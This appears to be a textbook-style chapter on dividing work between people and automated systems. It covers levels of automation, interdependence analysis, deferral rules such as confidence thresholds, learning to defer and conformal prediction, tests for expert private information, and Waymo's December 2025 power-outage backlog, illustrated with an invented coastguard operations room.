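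Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a later, ten-level version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
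| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to do so in that case |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

To use the scale, a designer must decide how much authority the machine has. Up to level 5 the officer is in the loop, and at level 6 she is on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the machine launches the lifeboat without telling her first. But a single number can't describe a program that collects weather data by itself and has no authority over the launch.

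For this reason, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets the designer choose a separate level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The coastguard program could gather positions and score alerts with almost no help, leave the decision to the officer, and page the lifeboat's crew automatically once she orders a launch. The designer judges each choice first by its effects on the person, such as her workload and situation awareness, and then by the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action could cause.

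Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed later research in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* and concluded that automating information gathering, analysis and action generally brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. They also note that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended no more than moderate automation of deciding and acting where the stakes are high, because a person who has to take over when the machine fails may not know what is going on.

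The levels are more useful for discussing automation than for specifying a design. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings complained that her engineering students took the numbers literally and would design to level five if she mentioned it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where the models' predictions often don't match observations.

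### Cummings's map and two flights

Cummings, an engineering professor and former navy pilot, wanted a way to make engineers think about the person early in a design. She started with the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour, based on skill, rules and knowledge, and added a fourth based on expertise.

| Behaviour | Example in a cockpit | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: practised, almost automatic correction of errors | Holding height, heading and speed | Automate it, if the sensors are reliable |
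| Rules: choosing a procedure and following it | Finding the right checklist for a warning light | Consider automating it, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge: forming a plan from a mental model | Deciding where to land without engines | Use the machine to organize and filter information |
| Expertise: judgement gained in varied and uncertain conditions | Coping with a failure that fits no procedure | Leave the reasoning to people, with the machine's help |

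The other axis of her map is uncertainty, which may come from the world or from the system's sensors, software and operators. The more uncertainty there is, the stronger the case for involving a person, even in simple tasks. A computer flies a steady course better than a pilot, who has trouble concentrating on one for more than 20 or 30 minutes, but this is true only while the computer's instruments work.

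Cummings illustrates the map with two accidents in 2009. In January, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it took off from New York. The captain imagined how landing at a nearby airport or in the Hudson River would go and chose the river. Everyone aboard survived. Cummings classes his decision as knowledge-based behaviour, but she also credits the Airbus's flight computers, which calculated the ideal gliding speed and adjusted the plane's pitch, a task that is hard for a pilot to do by hand.

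She also mentions a button that seals the aircraft before it lands on water, but according to the US accident investigators, the crew ran out of time before they reached that step of the checklist. The investigators' report contains a better example of cooperation. The captain started a small auxiliary generator early, and its electricity helped keep the computers' protection against stalling at full strength, which in turn helped him.

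In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people aboard died. Cummings attributes the crash to pilot error and says the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. French investigators also found problems in the machine's behaviour. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the computer treated the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, the right response, could therefore set the warning off again.

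Both aircraft were highly automated, so the amount of automation doesn't explain the difference. The uncertainty on Flight 1549 came from outside the aircraft, and the computers kept doing a narrow job with good data. On Flight 447, the system's own sensors were the source of the uncertainty, and the autopilot handed all the flying back to the crew with little explanation. A designer should therefore work out what the machine will do when its inputs fail and what the person will see at that moment.

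Several of Cummings's judgements about machines are out of date. She thought computers were not yet capable of knowledge-based reasoning, and especially not of true expertise. Language models can now handle some cases no programmer foresaw, and an AI system has won the Metaculus Cup. She considered learning from unlabelled data immature, but language models now do most of their learning this way. She also thought that following a traffic officer's gestures would be extremely difficult for a driverless car. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, although remote staff still provide advice in unusual situations.

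Her warnings about brittleness have lasted better. At the 2018 workshop, she showed that a few pieces of tape could make a vision system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. D'Amour's team later found the same kind of weakness in image classifiers. And an optimizing program still uses only the variables somebody has given it.

Deciding a benefits claim mostly means applying rules, yet in the Colorado cases the language models that did this well usually went wrong once facts were missing. This suggests that, for these models, uncertainty predicts errors better than a task's position on the scale from skill to expertise. The kind of uncertainty also matters, because a program may be able to fetch a missing fact, but people have to decide what the goal is when that is unsettled.

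### The work that automation creates

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the idea behind all lists of human and machine strengths, that a designer can replace a weak part, whether person or machine, with a stronger one and leave the rest of the system unchanged. In practice, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines work well together instead of who does what.

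Suppose the invented coastguard officer spends three minutes reading each of 1,000 alerts a month, or 50 hours in total. If a language model summarizes them and she reads each summary in one minute, then by the logic of Fitts's list the station saves about 33 hours. But she doubts one summary in ten, and spends 12 minutes on each of these finding the original message and tracing the source of the discrepancy. That adds 20 hours, so the station actually saves about 13. Tracing a summary's mistakes is also a new skill, and the station has no training for it.

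*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six tasks for a person who supervises an automatic system: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. A designer can estimate how long each task will take before promising that automation will save time.

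The objection applies most strongly to the lists. Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, so they judged each level of automation by its effects on the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that Fitts's field tried from the beginning to make people as reliable as the machines it compared them with.

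De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of teamwork are useful for showing what to consider, but don't settle whether an engineer should automate a function, and are hard to test because they make so few definite predictions. The complaint is reasonable, since somebody still has to decide whether the coastguard program may page the crew. Designers need a method that leads to such decisions and also reveals the new work. The most detailed attempt at one came from robotics.

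### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) begins with the ways people and machines rely on each other. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the job can't be done without help, as when a robot that can't open doors needs somebody to open them. Others are soft, meaning that the job is possible without help but goes better with it, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues' observations suggest that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones. Allocation methods tend to miss these dependencies because each function already has an owner.

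Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A designer can apply the substitution objection by looking for the new needs that each solution creates.

The analysis has five steps.

1. Break the job into subtasks, and list the knowledge, skills, senses and resources each one requires.
2. For each subtask, consider every person or machine that could lead it. Rate each as able to do it reliably, able but not fully reliable, able to do only part of it, or unable.
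3. Rate everyone else as a supporter. A supporter may be essential, may make the work more reliable, may make it more efficient, or may have nothing to add.
4. Choose which of these relationships to support, and write down what each requires.
5. After building each feature, check whether it has weakened any of the other relationships.

The requirements in step 4 are of three kinds.

- **Observability:** each side can see what it needs to know about the other's status and about the task.
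- **Predictability:** each side behaves consistently enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each side can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Johnson and colleagues use an example from earlier work by Terrence Fong, in which a robot can steer around obstacles but sometimes can't tell whether it could drive over one. A person can help if she sees a picture of the obstacle (observability), if the robot reliably asks before going on (predictability), and if her answer changes its route (directability). More of each isn't always better, since irrelevant information gets in the way. The aim is to provide enough of each to support the relationships the designer has chosen.

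They applied the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. This often failed, because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator no longer had a chance to check. Next, they let the operator step through the script and preview each movement, but if anything was wrong she had to abort and start again. In the version that worked, she could also change, repeat or skip a step. The robot's skill at grasping stayed much the same throughout, but the operator became better able to see and correct what it was doing.

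The team also kept an awkward backup control for moving the arm one joint at a time. Operators used a simpler method for 99% of arm commands, but without the backup the team would have failed three of its five hose runs. Frequency of use was therefore a poor measure of whether the backup was worth keeping.

Johnson and colleagues' team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result is encouraging, but the contest wasn't a controlled test of the method, because the teams also differed in programmers, software and practice. The contest also had a fixed goal. When two alerts require the same lifeboat, the method's table can show that the officer and the coxswain depend on each other, but they can't use it to decide whose rescue comes first.

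### Three ways to combine judgements

Cummings claimed that people and computers are far more powerful as a team than either is alone, especially under uncertainty. Her evidence includes an experiment in which an operator who coached a group of search robots improved their results by up to 50%, and a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who had one each. The averages in the review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone are less favourable, so a designer can't take the benefit for granted. It may depend on whether the person or the machine goes first.

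**The machine proposes and the person decides.** This is level 4 on the scale, and the most familiar arrangement. It is fast, and works well if the person can check a proposal more easily than produce one. An officer can check a proposed search area against the tide tables in a minute. The arrangement is riskier in ambiguous cases, where the first explanation she reads may shape how she interprets everything else. Sheridan noted that if a model gives a possibility a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. Similarly, an officer who considers only the program's list will not consider a possibility missing from it, whatever the evidence.

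**The person proposes a plan and the machine criticises it.** In the 1980s, Perry Miller at Yale University built ATTENDING, a program in which an anaesthetist entered a plan for a patient and received comments on its risks and possible alternatives. The plan draws from the start on what only the person knows, and the program checks for things she has missed. In the coastguard room, the officer might write "loose beacon, keep checking", and the program could return a comment that the last three positions fit a drifting boat equally well.

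This takes more of her time, because she has to form a plan and enter it before she gets any help. The program also needs her reasons, or it will flag a problem as ignored when she has already solved it by telephone. If it returns no comments, she may take that as approval, so it should state what it checked, for example "positions and weather checked, no information about the crew".

**The machine generates many possible futures, and people choose a plan that works acceptably in most of them.** The best-known version is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners have used it for problems such as water supply, where nobody can give firm probabilities for rainfall and demand decades ahead. People first list the possible plans, the facts they are unsure of and the results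 they care about. A computer then tests each plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of values for those facts and looks for what the failures have in common. People use these patterns to improve the plans, test them again and choose one.

One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose the invented station has to decide where to keep its only lifeboat during a regatta. This table gives the minutes the lifeboat would take to reach a crew in the water.

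| Plan | Crew to the north | Crew to the south | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| North harbour | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| South harbour | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Anchored midway | 45 | 45 | 25 |

If the managers were 80% sure that any emergency would be in the north, the north harbour would have the shortest average journey:

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34 minutes.

But if a crew can survive for only an hour in the water, under that plan help would reach a crew in the south too late. Anchoring midway is never the fastest choice, but it gets help to the crew in time in either case, and the managers can work this out without knowing how likely each case is.

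A real analysis would also vary the wind, the number of boats and whether the neighbouring station could help. Suppose the midway plan succeeded in 810 of 1,000 simulated weekends. The computer selects combinations to cover the range of possibilities, regardless of how likely each one is, so this would not mean the plan had an 81% chance of success. The 190 failures would be more informative. If nearly all of them occurred when the neighbouring lifeboat was under repair, the managers could phone on Friday to ask whether it was working.

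Robust decision making suits plans made in advance, but it is too slow for most live alerts. The computer can test only futures that its model can represent, so if nobody thought of gas in a moored boat's cabin, none of the 1,000 weekends will include it. The method also needs people to agree on their goals, though it can help them agree by showing which disagreements affect the choice of plan. Irons and colleagues cite a suggestion that back-and-forth collaboration may suit new situations where neither person nor machine has a ready answer. An officer facing a strange alert could work this way on a small scale by asking the program for several ways the next hour might go and choosing a first step that makes sense in most of them.

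### The coastguard room, subtask by subtask

The following division of work for the invented operations room combines these methods. It assumes that every alert reaches the officer. If the program closed some alerts itself, the station would need separate rules for which cases the program hands over to the officer.

| Subtask | Who leads | Who supports | What the supporter must be able to see | What happens if either fails |
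|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the alert | Program | Officer | The data behind the score, and whether the beacon model is new to the program | If the program fails, she treats the alert as unscored, not as low risk. If she misses a bad score, a real emergency may wait in the queue. |
| Phone the owner and harbour | Officer | Program, which finds numbers and lists calls not yet made | Her log of calls and answers | If the program fails, she uses a printed list. If she skips a call, the program reminds her. |
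| List possible explanations | Officer | Language model, as critic | Her list, her reasons and the call log | If the model fails, she asks a colleague. If she leaves out an explanation, the model may supply it. |
| Forecast the boat's drift | Program | Officer | The time and accuracy of each position | If the program fails, she plots a rough course by hand. If she misses an old position, the search may start in the wrong place. |
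| Call in the crew | Officer | Program, which pages them on her order | Her order, and each crew member's reply | If paging fails, she telephones. If she doesn't decide within an agreed time, the program alerts a second officer. |
| Launch | Officer | Coxswain, who commands the boat | Her reasons, the position and the state of the sea | If she can't act, the second officer takes over. If the coxswain can't be reached, she asks a neighbouring station. |
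| Choose between two alerts | Officer, following priorities that the managers have agreed | Program, which estimates journey times | Both positions, and which boats are available | If the program fails, she estimates the times from a chart. If she can't choose, she calls the duty manager and asks nearby ships to help. |

The program leads where it has plenty of data or a calculation to do, and the officer leads where private information or an unsettled goal matters most. Fitts's list would have produced much the same first two columns. The fourth column lists the additional design work. For example, the program can't remind the officer about a call unless she logs her calls, a new task for her. If logging takes too long, she will stop during a busy night, and the reminders will be wrong. The program could fill in the number and time of each call so that she enters only what she learned.

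The last column assumes that one side still works when the other fails, which isn't always true. If the beacon's position stops updating, the drift forecast will be wrong, and the officer, looking at the same map, will have no reason to doubt it. The map should show the age of the last position beside it, and the officer should be able to get a new position without going through the program, such as by asking a nearby ship.

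## Deciding which cases the machine hands to a person

So far, every alert in the invented coastguard room has reached the officer. If the program may close some alerts and launch for others by itself, the station needs a rule for deferral, which means handing a particular case to a person. Each handover takes the officer's time, and she makes mistakes too, so a program that defers at the slightest doubt isn't necessarily safer than one that defers less often. The rule should pick out the alerts where her judgement improves the decision enough to justify the time it takes.

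### What a review is worth

Suppose a launch costs the station 5 units, whether or not the emergency is real. A missed emergency costs 100, and an officer's review costs 0.5. After review, officers launch for 90% of the real alerts and 15% of the false ones. The program sorts the month's 1,000 alerts into three bands by score. The last three columns give the cost of each way of handling a band.

| Band | Alerts | Real | Close all | Launch for all | Review all |
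|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 7 | 700 | 3,500 | 971 |
| Unclear | 250 | 18 | 1,800 | 1,250 | 560 |
| High | 50 | 25 | 2,500 | 250 | 406 |

In the unclear band, the reviews cost 125. Officers launch for about 16 of the 18 real emergencies, which costs 81, and miss the other two, which costs 180. They also launch for about 35 false alarms, which costs 174. The total is 560, less than half the cost of launching for every alert.

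Only the unclear band should go to the officer. The program would close the low-band alerts and launch for the high-band ones. This would cost 1,510 units for the month, compared with 2,200 with no reviews and 1,938 with a review of every alert. Reviews do harm in the high band because officers would dismiss one real emergency in ten, and those misses alone would cost as much as launching for all 50 alerts.

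The same figures give a rule for a single alert. If p is the probability that it is real, closing it costs 100p and launching costs 5. A review costs

0.5 + p(0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) + (1 − p)(0.15 × 5) = 1.25 + 13.75p.

A review is the cheapest of the three options when p is between about 1.4% and 27%. The average p is 1% in the low band, 7% in the unclear band and 50% in the high band.

The result for the unclear band is robust. Reviews there stop being worthwhile only if the officers' catch rate falls below about 50%, which could happen if automation bias led them to defer to the score. The result for the low band is much less robust. If officers launched for fewer than 7% of its false alarms, instead of 15%, that band would be worth reviewing too. They might well do so, since a low-band false alarm may be easier to recognize than an unclear one. The station should measure the rates separately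 for each band.

Reviewing the low band would also be worthwhile if a missed emergency cost more than about 143 units. At a cost of 100, the lowest-cost policy leaves about nine real emergencies a month unanswered, seven in the low band and about two that officers miss in the unclear band. The managers should see that number before they agree to a cost of 100.

### Confidence thresholds

A rule of this kind is a confidence threshold. The program acts alone when its estimate is close enough to either end of the scale and defers otherwise. C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s, worked out the simplest version. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every handover a penalty of d, the program should defer whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − d. If d is 0.1, it defers when that probability is below 90%. Chow's rule gives every handover the same penalty,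 while the coastguard formula also allows for the officer's mistakes.

Both versions assume that the program's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 3% of the alerts it scores at 3% turn out to be real. They also assume that somebody has chosen the threshold for the right reason. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three American hospitals. Doctors can rate such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The paper compares the doctors' decisions with rules that would admit every patient above a certain score.

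| Rule | Patients admitted | Share of patients needing admission who were admitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Admit above 1 | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| Admit above 2 | 73% | 97% | 66% |
| Admit above 7 | 40% | 73% | 79% |

The rule that makes the most correct decisions would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission. Clinical guidelines instead treat patients with a score of 0 or 1 as safe to discharge. A program that discharged these patients by itself would leave physicians with a fifth fewer patients to assess, but roughly 4% of those it discharged would have a bad outcome, such as urgent treatment or death within 30 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm from wrong decisions and the work saved, as it does for the coastguard's low band.

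A threshold fails when the machine is confidently wrong. Suppose a new type of beacon comes into use, and the program gives its alerts low scores even when they are real. The low band still has 700 alerts, but 100 of them now come from the new beacon, and 15 of these are real. The other 600 include six real ones, so the proportion of real alerts in the band rises from 1% to 3%. Closing the whole band now costs 2,100 units, compared with 1,164 for reviewing it, but the program keeps closing alerts because the scores have not changed.

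The designer can also have the program defer unfamiliar cases, whatever their score. If the program hands over the 100 alerts from the new beacon and closes the other 600, the band costs 931 units, less than reviewing everything. This works only when somebody has told the program which beacons are new. Other changes will go unnoticed unless officers also audit a random sample of the alerts the program closes.

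### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold uses only how sure the machine is, and assumes that officers are equally accurate on all cases. Suppose that in fog the program is right about 70% of alerts and the officers about 62%, because nobody on shore can see anything. For boats from a staffed marina, the program is right about 90% of the time and the officers about 98%, because they can call the marina. A program that defers when it is less than 80% sure will hand over the fog alerts and keep the marina ones. With 100 alerts of each kind, this would get 152 right, while keeping the fog alerts and handing over the marina ones would get 168 right.

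In learning to defer, the designer trains the model on the officers' past decisions as well as the outcomes, so that it learns where they do better. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sets out the standard form. Let e_j(x) be the answer that decision-maker j gives to case x, y the right answer, and ψ the cost of giving one when the other is right. The ideal rule sends x to whichever j has the lowest expected value of

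ψ(e_j(x), y), given x.

The program can itself be one of the decision-makers. The rule compares the program with each officer case by case, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold.

Training such a rule is hard because a handover either happens or doesn't, while training relies on small adjustments that improve a smooth score. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) develops one solution, which treats each expert as an extra label. A program that sorts alerts into "real" and "false" with two officers on duty would gain the labels "ask the first officer" and "ask the second officer". The designer then trains the program with a smooth substitute for the true loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) derives a family of such substitutes for several experts.

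*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) separates the two jobs. One part of the model estimates how likely each answer is, another estimates how likely each expert is to be right, and a simple rule compares them. The paper proves that as the training score approaches its best possible value, the deferral rule approaches the best possible rule. With one expert and equal weights, however, the accuracy gap is at most 2√2 times the square root of the training-score gap, so a training-score gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the rule's accuracy is within 28 percentage points of the best. It will often be much closer, but the designer has to test it to find out.

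In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues applied a learned deferral rule to past breast-screening cases in the UK. They reported fewer false alarms than under the usual double reading, with no more missed cancers and less work for the radiologists. They simulated the handovers from decisions the radiologists had already made, so the study can't show how radiologists would behave if the program sent them only selected cases.

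The same gap affects the main assumption of the method's standard theory, that experts behave the same way whichever cases they are given. An officer who used to see every alert and now sees only the puzzling ones may become slower, more tired or more inclined to launch. The method also needs past cases with both the officer's decision and the true outcome, but the coastguard seldom learns the outcome of alerts it closed, and a new officer has no past cases.

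Whether the officer sees the program's answer also matters. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, distinguishes oversight, in which the machine answers and a person accepts or rejects the answer, from abstention, in which only one of them answers each case. Most learning to defer is abstention. If the station shows officers the program's score on handed-over alerts, records of decisions they made without the score no longer reliably predict how well they will do.

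### Conformal prediction sets

In a third method, the program returns a short list of answers instead of one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, builds the list so that it contains the right answer at a stated rate. The usual version has four steps.

1. Set aside n past cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate how badly the program did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
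3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. To include the right answer at a rate of at least 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new case, list every answer to which the program gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 199 past alerts and a target of 90%, q is the 180th score. If q is 0.85, the list includes every explanation with a probability of at least 15%. For a new alert, the program assigns 55% to a loose beacon, 30% to a disabled boat, 10% to an accidental test and 5% to a sinking boat. The list contains the loose beacon and the disabled boat, which call for different actions, so the program hands the alert to the officer. If every explanation on the list called for the same action, the program could act alone.

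The guarantee holds even if the program is poor, although a poor program produces long lists. It assumes only that the new and past cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Alerts from a new type of beacon break this assumption, so a conformal list can be short and still omit the right answer, just as a wrong answer can pass a confidence threshold.

The rate is also an average over all cases, so it can hide the worst errors, such as leaving the sinking boat off the list in the example. If the only answers are "real" and "false", a program can reach a rate of 95% by always listing "false" alone. The designer can prevent this by calculating q separately for real emergencies, so that the promised rate applies to them. This takes at least 19 past emergencies for a rate of 95%, and at least 99 for a rate of 99%. The station gets about 50 emergencies a month,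 but it mostly knows about those it launched for. The calculation therefore leaves out emergencies that officers missed, and the program may miss the same kind.

A list can also help the officer once she has the case. In a 2024 randomized trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Unlike a fixed-length list, a conformal list is longer when the program is less sure, so people can see how unsure it is.

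### Testing whether experts hold private information

Handing a case to a person is worthwhile only if the person can do something with it that the machine can't. Often the person has private information, meaning knowledge about the case that isn't in the machine's input. Comparing their accuracy won't reveal this, because an officer may be wrong more often than the machine and still learn things by telephone that the machine never receives.

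Alur and Laine's team devised a test for this and applied it to the bleeding patients. Call the machine's inputs X, the expert's decision Ŷ and the outcome Y. The test starts from the hypothesis that the expert has nothing to add, which in symbols is

Y ⫫ Ŷ | X.

If an expert has no information beyond the recorded inputs, the expert's decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same inputs. To test this, the researchers paired patients whose nine inputs were identical, or as close as possible. They counted the physicians' errors, then tossed a virtual coin for each pair, swapped the two decisions on heads, and counted the errors again. They repeated this 1,000 times. If the physicians had no private information, their real decisions should have done no better than the swapped ones, apart from luck.

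The coastguard could do the same with two alerts that look identical to the program, one real and one false. Suppose the officer launched for one and closed the other. If she launched for the real one, swapping her decisions would make both wrong. If she had no information beyond the program's, she would have been just as likely to launch for the false one. The station learns nothing from pairs with the same outcome or the same decision, so it needs many pairs.

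Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance is far below one in 1,000, so the physicians knew something useful that the inputs didn't capture. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but aren't among the nine inputs. Even so, a simple rule of admitting patients with a score above 1 made more correct decisions than the physicians did and caught nearly as many of the patients who needed admission.

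The result applies to those nine inputs. A program that also received the patient's list of medicines might capture some of what the physicians knew, so a designer who gets a positive result should check whether the missing fact could be recorded. Alur and colleagues also warn that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome, and only patients in hospital can receive it. In these hospitals a specialist usually chose the treatment after the emergency physician had decided on admission, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. A negative result is weak evidence, because when the program has many inputs, few pairs of cases are similar enough to compare.

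The test shows that experts know something but doesn't identify the cases where their knowledge helps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) give a way to find those cases in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. Their method groups cases that look the same to the algorithm and checks within each group whether the expert's judgement predicts the outcome. The program then uses the expert's judgement only in the groups where it does. They found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement improved predictions for particular cases, which the method could identify in advance. The cases in a group need not be identical. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) requires only that no model of a chosen kind can predict the outcome within the group more than weakly.

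The unclear band illustrates such a gain. The program gives each of the band's 250 alerts about a 7% chance of being real. At the catch and false-launch rates given earlier, officers would launch for 51 of them, and about 32% of those would be real. They would close the other 199, of which fewer than 1% would be real. Officers who only reread the program's data could not separate the alerts this way, and the station could skip their reviews.

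### When the cases arrive together

All these rules apply to one case at a time, as if an officer were always free. If a review takes ten minutes, the unclear band needs about 42 hours of work a month, which one officer on duty at a time could easily manage. But if a storm brings 12 unclear alerts in an hour, one every five minutes, the officer falls five minutes further behind with each alert, and the twelfth waits 55 minutes. A monthly average doesn't show this delay because unclear alerts cluster in storms, when wind both sets off the beacons and makes the alerts hard to judge.

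On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

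Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. The cars are designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. According to The Voice of San Francisco, it did not stop sooner partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also proved too optimistic.

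The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours. One car could account for several of these stops, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe them as more than 1,500 cars. Some stops were due to ordinary traffic, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Still, SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes. The overload also spread to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, where KQED reports that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

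### Why the requests came at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars send requests for help, which all seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose.

Such a system can work well on ordinary days and still fail when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask about once every two hours, independently of one another, and each request takes a worker one minute to answer. About 25 requests arrive each minute and rarely more than 40, so 70 workers can answer them without delay. If 500 cars then reach traffic lights that have lost power and ask within the same minute, the last will wait about seven minutes, possibly with traffic behind it.

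The calculation for an ordinary day relies on the cars requesting help independently. In a power cut, the same problem affects all of them, and because they run the same software, they all request help at about the same level of uncertainty. Human drivers would vary in their caution. Delays can also cause further delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. He suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays longer than a shortage of workers alone would.

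Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Software and operations are hard to separate here, because the rule for when to ask a person is part of the software. Waymo says the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early deployment that it has had to adjust to its present scale. A threshold that suited a small fleet sent too many cases to people once the fleet had grown, even if each request was sensible on its own.

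More workers would help, and Missy Cummings, whose map of tasks appears above, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. But hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same request, so answering it once for all of them would take less work. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. Cars at dark signals in a marked region no longer need to request help, a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

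The update is safe if the confirmations added little, which the company could check with the test for private information. If workers almost always told the cars to go ahead, and their few refusals were unrelated to real danger, the requests only caused delay. But if workers were spotting hazards that the cars had missed, the update has removed a useful check in the conditions where drivers are most confused. Waymo has not published the share of requests that changed what a car did. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show whether the confirmations helped, because the company has not said how many followed one.

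A fix for power cuts doesn't address other shared causes of requests. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars failed to get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams. A designer can't list every such event in advance but can have the system raise an alarm whenever requests of any one kind or from any one place rise sharply.

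### What the machine should do while it waits

A machine is still acting while it waits for help, even if it only stands still. Smith argues that a car waiting for remote help should keep moving safely or reach a state of low risk, not pause in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull off the road if they can't communicate with a remote worker in time. The cars that stood at junctions in San Francisco had not done so, possibly because a designer had planned for a broken connection but not for a working one with nobody free to answer. The machine should handle both cases the same way, by starting a timer when it asks for help and moving to a fallback when time runs out.

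A situation can still be dangerous after a person answers. The Markey report cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo maintains that its cars can reject such advice. The fallback and the limits on what a car will do therefore have to work even when a person has replied.

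The coastguard's cost table already provides a fallback for unclear alerts that nobody reviews, since launching has a lower average cost than closing the alert. An alert that has waited too long should therefore move towards a launch and never close automatically. While it waits, the program can take steps that require little effort and are easy to reverse, such as fetching the beacon's next position and paging the lifeboat's crew. If several alerts run out of time together and there is only one boat, the program should call a second officer and the neighbouring station, because the table assumes a boat for every launch.

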